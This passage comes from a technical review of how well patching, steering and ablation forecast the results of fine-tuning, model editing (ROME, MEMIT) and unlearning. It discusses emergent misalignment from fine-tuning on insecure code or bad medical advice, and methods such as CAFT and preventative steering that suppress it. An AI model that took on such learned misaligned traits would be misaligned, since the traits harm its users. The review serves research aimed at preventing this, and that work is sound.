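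CAFT also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code in one Qwen and one Mistral model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) judges that CAFT gives a better trade-off than early stopping, which needs no interventions, but notes that CAFT requires separate interpretability work for every model. Early stopping is still a strong alternative, since on average 93% of task learning took place before misalignment appeared.

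*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ablating a direction during training with ablating it at inference, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Both reduced misalignment on general questions. Ablation during training preserved the style of the model's medical answers, which scored 2.85 for matching the training data, higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. With ablation at inference, the score was only 1.18, and the model engaged with the medical context just 33% of the time. An inference-time test would therefore have correctly predicted the drop in misalignment, but it would also have predicted damage to the medical answers that ablation during training didn't cause. But the inference-time ablation was done on a model that had already learned the bad advice, so the result doesn't show what ablating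 the direction in the model before fine-tuning would have predicted.

Removing a direction doesn't always remove the concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a concept in an image classifier can remain encoded in a form that a linear detector misses.

### Separating the activations from the gradients

Adding a direction and removing it can both prevent emergent misalignment, which is puzzling because they ought to have opposite effects. In a forum exchange about this, Casademunt split CAFT into two parts.

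Part of ablation's effect comes from changing the activations. Setting x to 0 is a form of steering whose sign depends on where x started. In the one-number example, if x starts at −0.5, ablation is the same as adding 0.5. If that shift stayed fixed, training would end at x = 0.5 instead of 1, so ablation would work like preventative steering. If x starts at 0.5, ablation is the same as adding −0.5, and training with that fixed shift would end at x = 1.5.

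The other part is the change to the gradient. Under full ablation, the output doesn't depend on x, so the gradient along that direction is zero and x stays where it started. But a real model has many other directions, and it may learn the trait through those during training.

Casademunt tested the two parts of CAFT separately on the Qwen and Mistral models. The activation-only version still subtracted the projection but let gradients pass through the direction as usual. It worked nearly as well as CAFT on one model but didn't reduce misalignment at all on the other. Ablating only the gradient failed on the first model and achieved most of CAFT's effect on the second.

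A commenter then predicted that ablation at inference would steer A towards misalignment, and steer B away from misalignment or in an unrelated direction. Casademunt tested a related prediction about training, but not this one about inference. The test replaced ablation with a constant vector. Ablation subtracts the projection, so the negative of the average projection over the training data imitates it. Training with this negative vector worked on A, and training with the positive one worked on B. In both cases, Casademunt had to make the vector about three to five times larger to get close to the full effect.

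These results fit the prediction, but they're indirect evidence. They show which sign helps in training, and we can conclude that this sign steers towards misalignment only if we accept the explanation behind preventative steering. The direct test would be to ablate the directions in each model before training and count the misaligned answers.

If the commenter is right, ablation at inference would make A look worse and B look no worse or better, although CAFT worked on both. The sign of the inference result would then indicate which part of CAFT was probably responsible for its effect, but not whether CAFT would succeed. That also depends on whether the model can learn the trait another way. Casademunt suggests that A, unlike B, had other misaligned directions that were easy to learn. Grant and colleagues saw something similar with their evil vector. When they removed the push along it,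 without forcing it either way, the evil score was 89.6, almost the same as after ordinary training.

Preventative steering can therefore use any direction that produces the behaviour, even one that training would never have changed. A developer can check whether a direction produces the behaviour by steering the model before training it. Blocking the gradient helps only along directions that training would otherwise use, and the developer usually finds these by training a model first.

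### When no prompt elicits the trait

*Inoculation Adapters* compares these methods with prompting in nine settings. In each, the training data teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one setting, the data were dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment.

The paper's own method replaces the prompt or vector with a LoRA. The researchers first train this inoculation adapter on different data that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze it and attach it to the model while a second LoRA learns the task, then discard the inoculation adapter. One variant learns how strongly to apply the adapter at each token. Another also weakens the second LoRA wherever the inoculation adapter is active.

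Averaged over the nine settings, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but lost more of the wanted trait than prompting or steering did. The first variant kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. The second kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as steering. A version of CAFT that took its directions from the inoculation adapter's effect on the activations did worse than these on average. The results are too uncertain to say how big the differences are.

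Prompting and steering also had an advantage in the four settings with emergent misalignment, where the researchers trained with three prompts and with vectors made from each, and reported whichever did best. A developer who had to choose a prompt or vector in advance would do worse on average.

The three settings where prompts couldn't elicit the unwanted trait are the most useful for judging a screen. Prompting did badly there, CAFT did slightly better, and steering worked in two of them, the cipher and the hate speech. On the base model, only the adapters suppressed any sycophancy.

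Steering worked in two of the three settings, which is surprising because its vectors came from prompts that didn't work. In all three settings, the untrained model's answers failed the standard filter, so the usual recipe would have produced no vector. The researchers instead kept the 100 pairs of answers with the largest difference in trait score, even if the difference was small. The averages still contained a usable direction, and the researchers added it at strength 5. A developer who rejected steering because the prompts elicited nothing would have missed both successes.

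An inoculation adapter requires only that training can teach the trait, so it may still work when a prompt fails. It needs its own training run, typically on about 5,000 examples, but these don't have to match the task, so the developer can reuse the adapter for other tasks. Before the main run, the developer can also check whether attaching the adapter lowers the loss on the task data, as it did in most of the settings. This check would be misleading for steering vectors, because Grant and colleagues' evil vector protected best at strengths where it raised the loss.

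## Choosing which layer to edit from patching results

A developer who wants to correct a fact in a model has to decide which layer's weights to change. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that patching results are not a reliable guide to this choice. Even if restoring the activations at layer 15 brings back a forgotten fact, layer 15 is not necessarily the best place to edit it. Researchers who edit models still cite this result when they explain how they chose their layers.

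### How causal tracing locates a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the first run, the experimenter saves every activation. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), so the input no longer identifies the landmark. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one token and one layer with the value saved from the first run. If this restores the right answer, that activation carried enough information to recover it.

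Hase and colleagues write the result as

tracing effect = p(o | s_noise, r, v) − p(o | s_noise, r),

where o is the true answer, s_noise the noised subject, r the rest of the prompt, and v the clean activation. In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean run and 0.001 on the corrupted run. Suppose that restoring one activation raises it to 0.6 (an invented figure). The tracing effect is then 0.6 − 0.001 = 0.599, or about 65% of the 0.922 that the noise removed.

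In practice, restoring a single MLP output has little effect, so Hase and colleagues restore five neighbouring layers at once. They then take the largest effect across all tokens as the score for the middle layer.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs seemed to account for most of this effect, since restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

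### From the trace to an edit

They built ROME on this conclusion. It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key (a vector representing the subject) into a value (a vector representing what the model knows about it). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the subject's average key k over several texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output. Finally, it changes the matrix to

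W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the MLP now outputs the new value for this subject. Including the matrix C, which describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, limits the damage to other facts.

The search for v is also an inference-time intervention, because the weights stay fixed until v is found. Unlike tracing, which restores an activation the model computed itself, ROME can use any vector that produces the new answer.

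To check that tracing had found the right place to edit, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many layers and tokens. On average, edits generalized best to paraphrases when made at the last subject token around layer 18, within the range tracing had identified. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), introduced MEMIT, which spreads each edit over a range of layers chosen by tracing.

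These comparisons averaged over many facts, so they couldn't show whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit it. This matters because tracing locates different facts in different layers. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers by default, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

### Testing the assumption fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true fact with a false replacement. They traced every fact and then edited it at layer 6 and at eight other layers from the first to the last, starting again from the original model each time. They measured success mainly with the rewrite score,

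(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98 ≈ 0.90.

If the assumption were right, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 would be the easiest to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success at that layer was −0.13, which is weak and in the wrong direction. At most other layers it was close to zero.

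They then measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores they could explain from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. They repeated this for MEMIT and for constrained fine-tuning, which is ordinary gradient training on the new fact with a limit on how far each weight can move.

| Editing method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 0.677 | 0.024 | 0.678 |
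| Constrained fine-tuning, one layer | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, five layers | 0.775 | 0.055 | 0.777 |

For a developer who already knows how well each layer works on average, tracing the individual fact adds almost nothing.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last (layer 28), so the figure of 0.947 doesn't mean that ROME needs a carefully chosen layer. The published prediction errors imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is roughly what we'd expect if edits at layer 28 nearly always failed and edits elsewhere nearly always worked. The layer number is therefore useful to a developer mostly for avoiding the last layer.

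Nearly all the edits succeed, which also weakens the test because it leaves little difference in success for tracing to explain. The paraphrase score, which measures whether the edit holds when the prompt is reworded, is more useful because the layer explains only 27.9% of its variance under ROME. That leaves plenty for tracing to explain, but adding it raises the figure only to 30.3%. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite and paraphrase scores with a score for leaving similar subjects unaffected, the correlation with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers, so larger tracing effects tended to go with worse edits.

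Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case the original result arose because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. Tracing added 0.002 to the variance explained. They also got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and zero ablation in place of tracing, so the failure isn't specific to one way of locating facts.

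### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing and editing differ in ways that might hide a real connection between them. Tracing starts from a noisy prompt and restores a true answer, while the standard edit starts from a clean prompt and inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems to find out which difference mattered. The table uses their example, a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance from tracing across the four editing methods.

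| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard edit) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave to the noisy prompt | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the university's name is noisy | 0.032 |

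Tracing noticeably helped with only one problem, Fact Forcing, which has the same noisy input and the same goal as tracing. It made almost no difference to erasing a fact, where one might expect it to help most because the developer wants to remove whatever is stored.

Hase and colleagues narrowed down the reason by comparing the problems. The choice of answer can't be the cause, because Fact Amplification also aims for the true answer and tracing added little there. Raising and lowering the probability of "Spain" also gave similar results, so the noise is the remaining candidate. A likely explanation is that noise removes the information about the subject, so the edit has to supply what is missing, as the restored activation does in tracing. On a clean prompt, the edit has to override information that is still there.

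Even in Fact Forcing, tracing results are only weakly linked to edit success. Tracing alone explained about 10% of the variance for constrained fine-tuning, but the choice of layer already accounted for most of that. With ROME, tracing added only 0.3 percentage points to the variance that layer explained. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, because developers don't need a model to answer questions about a subject it can't identify.

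### Why edits work where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others. This could happen because every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" and layer 12 adds nothing to any city's score. Tracing would point to layer 5, since restoring layer 12 has no effect. But if the developer edits layer 12 to add 10 to the score for "Paris", the model answers "Paris", even though layer 5 still adds 4 to the score for "Seattle".

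Tracing shows which activations carry the information the model currently uses. An edit's success depends on whether a new output from the edited layer can change the answer, and a layer that currently contributes nothing may do this very well. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured, similarly, that a fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle layers. If that is right, there is little reason to look for the layer that holds a particular fact before editing it.

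Makelov and colleagues (2023) work out a more detailed mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

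Running the network on x = 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1). If we then patch in the activation from x = 3, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, the activation becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch changes the answer completely without changing the third number, which normally carries it. It does this by using the difference in the first number to make the second nonzero.

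Makelov and colleagues found that ROME edits to layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL closely resemble interventions of this kind. When they removed the part of the intervention that can't affect the output by itself, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They expect suitable directions to exist in almost any MLP between a component that writes information and one that reads it. A small edit could therefore work in any of those layers, whether or not the layer helps recall the fact.

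Makelov and colleagues call it an illusion to conclude from such a patch that the direction normally carries the information. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the definition also counts some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and they attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the tiny network, describing the hidden activation with different axes makes the "illusory" direction the meaningful one. The disagreement is about what counts as a good explanation of the model, and neither side's argument makes tracing a better guide to where an edit will work.

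### When steering picks the location

Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar gap between steering and training in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They wanted to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and steered each head along the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. This worked much better than steering random sets of 16 heads, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. A developer would reasonably have concluded that the chosen heads were the right ones to train.

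They then trained a small weight update restricted to the chosen heads, using a preference method similar to DPO. This made the model about as truthful and informative as unrestricted training did, but updates restricted to the random heads often did as well. They also trained 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted result, and none of those five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

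The steering test probably failed as a forecast because an average difference can be mostly noise in a head that doesn't separate true answers from false ones. As with the image models, training can find a vector that works even when an averaged one doesn't.

### What tracing can still narrow down

Hase and colleagues still think tracing has some use. It drew attention to MLPs and to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Tracing may be able to identify a promising region of the model even though it can't choose the best layer for each fact.

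Later results mostly fit this. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers. The layers chosen by tracing did slightly better at making the edit (95.2% against 94.8%) and clearly better on a harder test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%). However, the last layers are a weak comparison, given how badly ROME did in the last layers of GPT-J.

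*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) provides a better test. These models fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo applied a four-layer edit at different depths in each model and compared its average success with the average tracing effect at the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in later layers even though the tracing effects had faded.

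A developer could not have foreseen the problem with Dream from the tracing results. Park and Jo also located facts in Dream with gradients and by zeroing MLP outputs, and the layer rankings from both methods correlated at 0.98 with those from tracing. Several methods can therefore agree on where a model recalls a fact without showing where to edit that fact.

The trace for a single fact also depends on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three different prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. An edit has to hold for all three wordings, so a developer would have to choose among the three layers.

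### Choosing by trial edits

Instead of tracing, a developer can edit a sample of facts at each layer and keep the layer that works best. This may take less time than tracing because ROME edits are quick. On one graphics card, Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours to trace their 652 facts and about eight to edit them all at eight layers with one method. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that tracing is slow because it needs a separate run for every combination of token and layer. For a ten-token prompt in a 28-layer model, that is 280 runs. Tracing would be the faster option for unlearning or longer fine-tuning, where each trial takes much longer than a ROME edit.

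Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) show in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* that one well-chosen layer is usually enough for a whole dataset. They edited facts from five datasets at every layer of three models. In most cases, the best single layer did nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact, and a tenth of the data was enough to find a layer about as good. The best single layer fell furthest short on a dataset of biographies, where tracing did much worse. The table gives the accuracy of the edits on that dataset.

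| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

They also propose a way to choose the layer without trial edits or patching. For each layer, they compute the gradient of the loss on the old answer and the gradient of the loss on the new one. They then pick the layer where the inner product of the two gradients, summed over a sample of facts, is largest. This was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while tracing was sometimes no faster than trying them all. On GPT-2 XL, the gradient method gave better overall results than tracing in nearly every comparison, though the average gain was only about 2%. Tracing still did better than choosing a layer at random.

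Many researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect in each of six models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to choose layers 3–10 of Gemma 2 2B, but also reports trial edits of 1,000 facts in eight candidate blocks, so readers can compare that choice with the alternatives.

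## Restricting fine-tuning to components found by patching

A developer can choose a layer by trial and error when each edit takes seconds, but not when each trial is a long fine-tuning run. Many researchers instead use locate-then-update. They intervene on the model before fine-tuning to find the circuit for a task, then train only that circuit. They usually hope to change one ability without damaging the others.

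This procedure relies on the forecast that the components that matter for a task now are the ones worth training. Beating full fine-tuning doesn't confirm this forecast, because freezing most of a model may limit the damage from fine-tuning regardless of which components are trained. A fair test also includes a comparison with training an equal number of randomly chosen components.

### Located components against random ones

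Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Alignment Forecasting*, ran this test in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They counted each weight matrix as a component, so an attention head has four and an MLP has two. A connection between two components belongs to the circuit if replacing the signal it carries with the signal from another prompt changes the output by more than a threshold. They patched in both directions, because patching in one direction can miss components that back each other up. To save time, they used an algorithm that learns which connections to keep, rather than patching each one separately.

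The main experiment trained Mistral-7B on short sums such as (2 − 8) − 4, with a second loss term to preserve its answers to science questions. One run trained every component. Another trained the 800 components in the arithmetic circuit, and a third trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. The mix matters because an MLP matrix has far more weights than an attention head's matrix.

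Training only the located components gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but was not substantially better than training the random components. On four other tasks, restricted training again did better than full training. A developer who compared the located components only with full training would have credited the circuit with a benefit that random components also provide. Chen and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters makes optimisation easier.

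The model has roughly 4,000 components by the paper's count, so the 800 chosen at random would include about a fifth of the circuit. But the other four fifths would have stayed frozen, which apparently did little harm.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of trainable components from 500 to 4,000. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 with located components and between 0.72 and 0.75 with random ones. They report that the located components did better at 3,000 to 3,500, but at that size the method trains nearly 80% of the components, so the circuit hardly restricts fine-tuning.

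It is unclear how much the model learned in any of these runs. According to the discussion of the main experiment, accuracy on arithmetic never rose above its starting level, but a table elsewhere in the paper shows a gain of 32.57 points from full training on the same task. If the first statement is right, the experiment mainly compared how well each method limited the damage from training.

### Circuits that move during training

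Chen and colleagues think localization fails because the circuit changes as the model trains. They measure the change with a circuit distance,

CD = Σ |I_after − I_before|,

where I is the effect of intervening on a connection and the sum runs over all connections. Suppose three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards. The distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.9. A developer who located the circuit before training would have frozen the third connection, which becomes the most important one.

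A second measure is circuit stability. The researcher finds the circuit twice, using a different random fifth of the data each time, and correlates the two rankings of connections. A low correlation means the circuit depends heavily on which examples the researcher used.

They tracked both measures while training all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The circuits moved on every task, and they moved even when the training data contained only questions Mistral already answered correctly. Attention circuits usually moved further than MLP circuits and were less stable. The table gives distances for Mistral, in units of 10⁻⁵. The first two tasks depend mostly on attention, and the last two rely more on facts stored in MLPs.

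| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (completing a repeated pattern) | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Facts from the FEVER dataset | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Facts from the zsRE dataset | 1.20 | 0.41 |

The gap between the columns may be partly an artefact. The distance is a sum, and the model has many more attention matrices than MLP matrices, so attention could score higher without any single connection moving further. Chen and colleagues adjust for the range of the effects but don't mention adjusting for the number of connections. Comparing tasks within a column avoids this problem, and both kinds of circuit moved less on the factual tasks. The gap also reversed when they trained Mistral to choose the right pronoun for a name, with its MLP circuit moving slightly further than its attention circuit (0.95 against 0.89).

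If moving circuits are the problem, localization should work better for tasks that depend on MLPs. Chen and colleagues tested this by trying to make a model unlearn two targets, induction and biology knowledge from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The forgetting score is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the target, and the last column gives its accuracy on the science questions it was supposed to keep answering.

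| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The results are in the predicted direction. For induction, training random components achieved 0.079 of the 0.082 improvement over full training that localized components achieved, or 96%. For biology, it achieved 0.031 of 0.051, or 61%, so localization made more difference. But the advantage over random is only 0.020, and full training retained slightly more accuracy than either restricted method. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with five random seeds and describe the variation as narrow, but they don't give its size for these figures. Two tasks are also very few for testing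 a general account of when localization works.

They also ran a more direct test on arithmetic. They trained the whole model, found the circuit in the trained version, and then trained only that circuit's components in the original model. This clearly improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. The result supports their explanation, since the procedure differed only in when they looked for the circuit. But the method can't be used as a screen, because finding the later circuit requires the training run that the screen was meant to avoid.

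A forecaster would need to estimate the later circuit from the original model. Chen and colleagues suggest using gradients for this. One of their three circuit-finding algorithms uses a gradient to estimate each patch's effect without running the patch. On the pronoun task, training the components it found gave an accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for the other two algorithms. On arithmetic, it gave 0.73, while the others gave 0.71 and 0.74. Its circuits changed least on both tasks, but the gain in accuracy is too inconsistent to show that gradients solve the problem.

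### Finding where a fact is looked up

Localization can also fail because it measures the wrong thing, even if the circuit doesn't move. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages in recalling that an athlete plays basketball. Early MLPs look up the fact and add it to the residual stream, then later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the answer, so it tends to favour the extraction stage. Training those components may stop the model from answering one kind of question while leaving the fact in the residual stream, where other components can still read it.

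Guo and colleagues tested this on two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B. For the sports facts, they trained probes (simple classifiers that read information from activations) at each layer to name an athlete's sport. The probes became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7 or 8, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. For facts from CounterFact, they used patching to find first the components that directly affect the answer, and then the MLPs whose output most affects those components.

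They then trained the chosen components to make the model forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives the share of questions the model still answered with "basketball" (lower is better), first in the format used for training and then as multiple choice. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

| Components trained | Training format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
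|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Random | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| All components | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

(Attribution patching is a fast approximation to patching that uses gradients.)

The first four methods trained the same number of parameters, so parameter count doesn't explain the differences between them. With attribution patching, most of the knowledge was still accessible on the multiple-choice test, even though the method looked perfect in the training format. Training the fact-lookup MLPs gave the best result on the multiple-choice test, better than training the whole model.

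Some of this gap may not reflect lost knowledge. There were four possible sports, so a model that had forgotten the answer and guessed would choose basketball about 25% of the time. A rate of 11% suggests that the model had learned to avoid the word. Guo and colleagues' other sports test doesn't have this weakness, because it changed the sports of randomly chosen athletes to different wrong answers. In that test, the fact-lookup edits carried over to multiple-choice questions better than any others, by more than 40 percentage points.

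The random control is also weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended on which components they trained, but they trained the random components at the rate they had tuned for those chosen by causal tracing. The random components showed little forgetting even in the training format, so their failure may come from the learning rate as much as from their location.

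Guo and colleagues also tested relearning by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and checking whether accuracy recovered on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the lost accuracy after fact-lookup edits and up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. But edits to random components, random MLPs or the whole model resisted relearning about as well as edits to the fact-lookup MLPs. Fact-lookup localization was therefore much better than causal tracing, but its advantage over no localization depended on the test.

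The CounterFact experiments are more relevant to forecasting than the sports ones because their localization used interventions instead of probes. Edits to the fact-lookup MLPs again held up best in multiple-choice questions. But when Guo and colleagues edited the facts in four batches, random components did better on paraphrased questions.

### Knowledge planted in known weights

Researchers can't usually check a localization directly, because nobody knows which weights of an ordinary model store a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which those weights are known. They continued training models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on text about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, which were the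 only weights that training on that group's text could change. They then used unlearning methods to try to remove the information about people in three groups and keep the rest.

Each method's score is an AUROC measuring how well its changes to the weights picked out the planted ones. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, scored 0.500, the same as random guessing. MemFlex, which chooses parts of the model by comparing gradients, also scored 0.500. SimNPO, which trains the model to forget without locating anything first, scored 0.515. An oracle that knew the planted weights and trained only those scored 0.915.

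The oracle also removed the target information most effectively. On the smaller model, 1.6% of the tokens in the target email addresses still matched the originals with the oracle, compared with 17.7% with SimNPO, 36.8% with MemFlex and 63.2% with AlphaEdit. On the larger model, removing email addresses cut MMLU accuracy by 28.8 points with SimNPO and 1.5 points with the oracle. When Boglioni and colleagues tried to restore the addresses by training on other people's details, the oracle's model leaked the fewest. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle.

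These results show that accurate localization could help a lot, but they aren't a fair test of patching. Boglioni and colleagues edited layers that earlier work had recommended for AlphaEdit instead of running causal tracing on their own models. More importantly, they scattered the planted weights evenly, so about 15% of the eligible weights in every matrix belong to the groups to be forgotten. Choosing one matrix over another therefore can't improve the score, and even a perfect test of which matrix matters most would look useless by this measure. In an ordinary model, knowledge may be concentrated in some matrices, which patching could then identify.

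The oracle may also have succeeded partly because it trained only 15% of the eligible weights. Chen and colleagues' random control shows that training fewer components can help by itself. Boglioni and colleagues didn't train an equally large random set of weights with the oracle's objective, so it's unclear how much choosing the right weights helped.

With SimNPO, a model can stop giving an answer even though the training doesn't target the weights where the answer was planted. SimNPO reduced matching tokens in licence numbers to 0.9% on the smaller model, with changes only slightly concentrated in the planted weights. Hase and colleagues found something similar for single-fact edits, which often work in layers where tracing finds little.

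### When localization has predicted success

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, make the best case for choosing components by patching. They removed hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge from three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patched activations between the two in both directions. They then scored each component by adding a measure of how necessary it is for the model to prefer the right answer to a measure of how sufficient it is.

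The method keeps the top-scoring fifth of the layers, then searches those for the best attention and MLP blocks, and finally for the best matrices. Within those matrices, it selects the 1% of weights with the largest product of weight and gradient, without using patching. It then removes directions associated with the hazardous questions and trains the selected weights to forget, while avoiding changes that would harm other abilities.

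On Qwen3-8B, this reduced average accuracy on the hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on five general tests. Training the whole model to forget reduced accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of localization from the effects of the other steps. When Das and Roy removed one step at a time, the balance between forgetting and general performance worsened most when they replaced the located components with unspecific ones.

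They also compared the located modules with the same number of random ones. The located modules generally produced more forgetting when the number was small or moderate. The gap narrowed as the number grew, since larger random sets are more likely to include modules that matter. Modules differ in size, so the two sets may not have contained the same number of weights. The comparison measured only forgetting, so it doesn't show that training only the located modules was better at sparing other abilities.

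Localization is therefore most promising when the developer can train only a small part of the model. Das and Roy's results also suggest that a small part is often enough. On Qwen3-8B, raising the share of editable weights from 1% to 5% lowered hazardous accuracy by only 2.4 points but cut general performance from 96.1% to 91.8% of its original level.

The clearest successes also involve factual knowledge, such as athletes' sports and hazardous biology. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that circuits for factual tasks move less, although Das and Roy didn't measure movement. Before training, a developer could check for low initial accuracy as a possible warning sign, which takes very little compute. Mistral's attention circuits moved by 0.89 to 1.12 on tasks where its initial accuracy was above 70%, and by 1.35 to 1.89 on tasks where it was below 40%. Nobody has shown that initial accuracy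 predicts how much better located components will do than random ones.

The patching test also has to match the result the developer wants. A component's effect on one answer poorly predicted whether unlearning would still work in another format. Its effect on the components that extract the fact was a better predictor. Even then, the model can usually relearn what it unlearned. Das and Roy's method slowed the return of hazardous knowledge under further training but didn't prevent it.

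These successes mostly involve removing or replacing something the model already knows. When the aim is to teach a skill the model lacks, the circuit found before training may implement a method that the model no longer uses afterward. The closest test of this case is arithmetic, where fine-tuning 800 random components worked about as well as fine-tuning the 800 found by patching.

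## Forecasting whether a change survives further training

Developers often train a model again after fixing a problem in it, and people who download an open model may fine-tune it for their own purposes. Either kind of training can undo the fix. Researchers can write some steering edits into a model's weights, which lets them study what later training does to a change whose exact form they know.

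### Writing a steering edit into the weights

Suppose a component adds h = Wz to the residual stream, where z is its input and W a weight matrix, and let d be a direction of length 1. Removing a fraction a of whatever the component writes along d gives

h′ = h − a d(dᵀh) = Wz − a d(dᵀWz) = (W − a ddᵀW)z.

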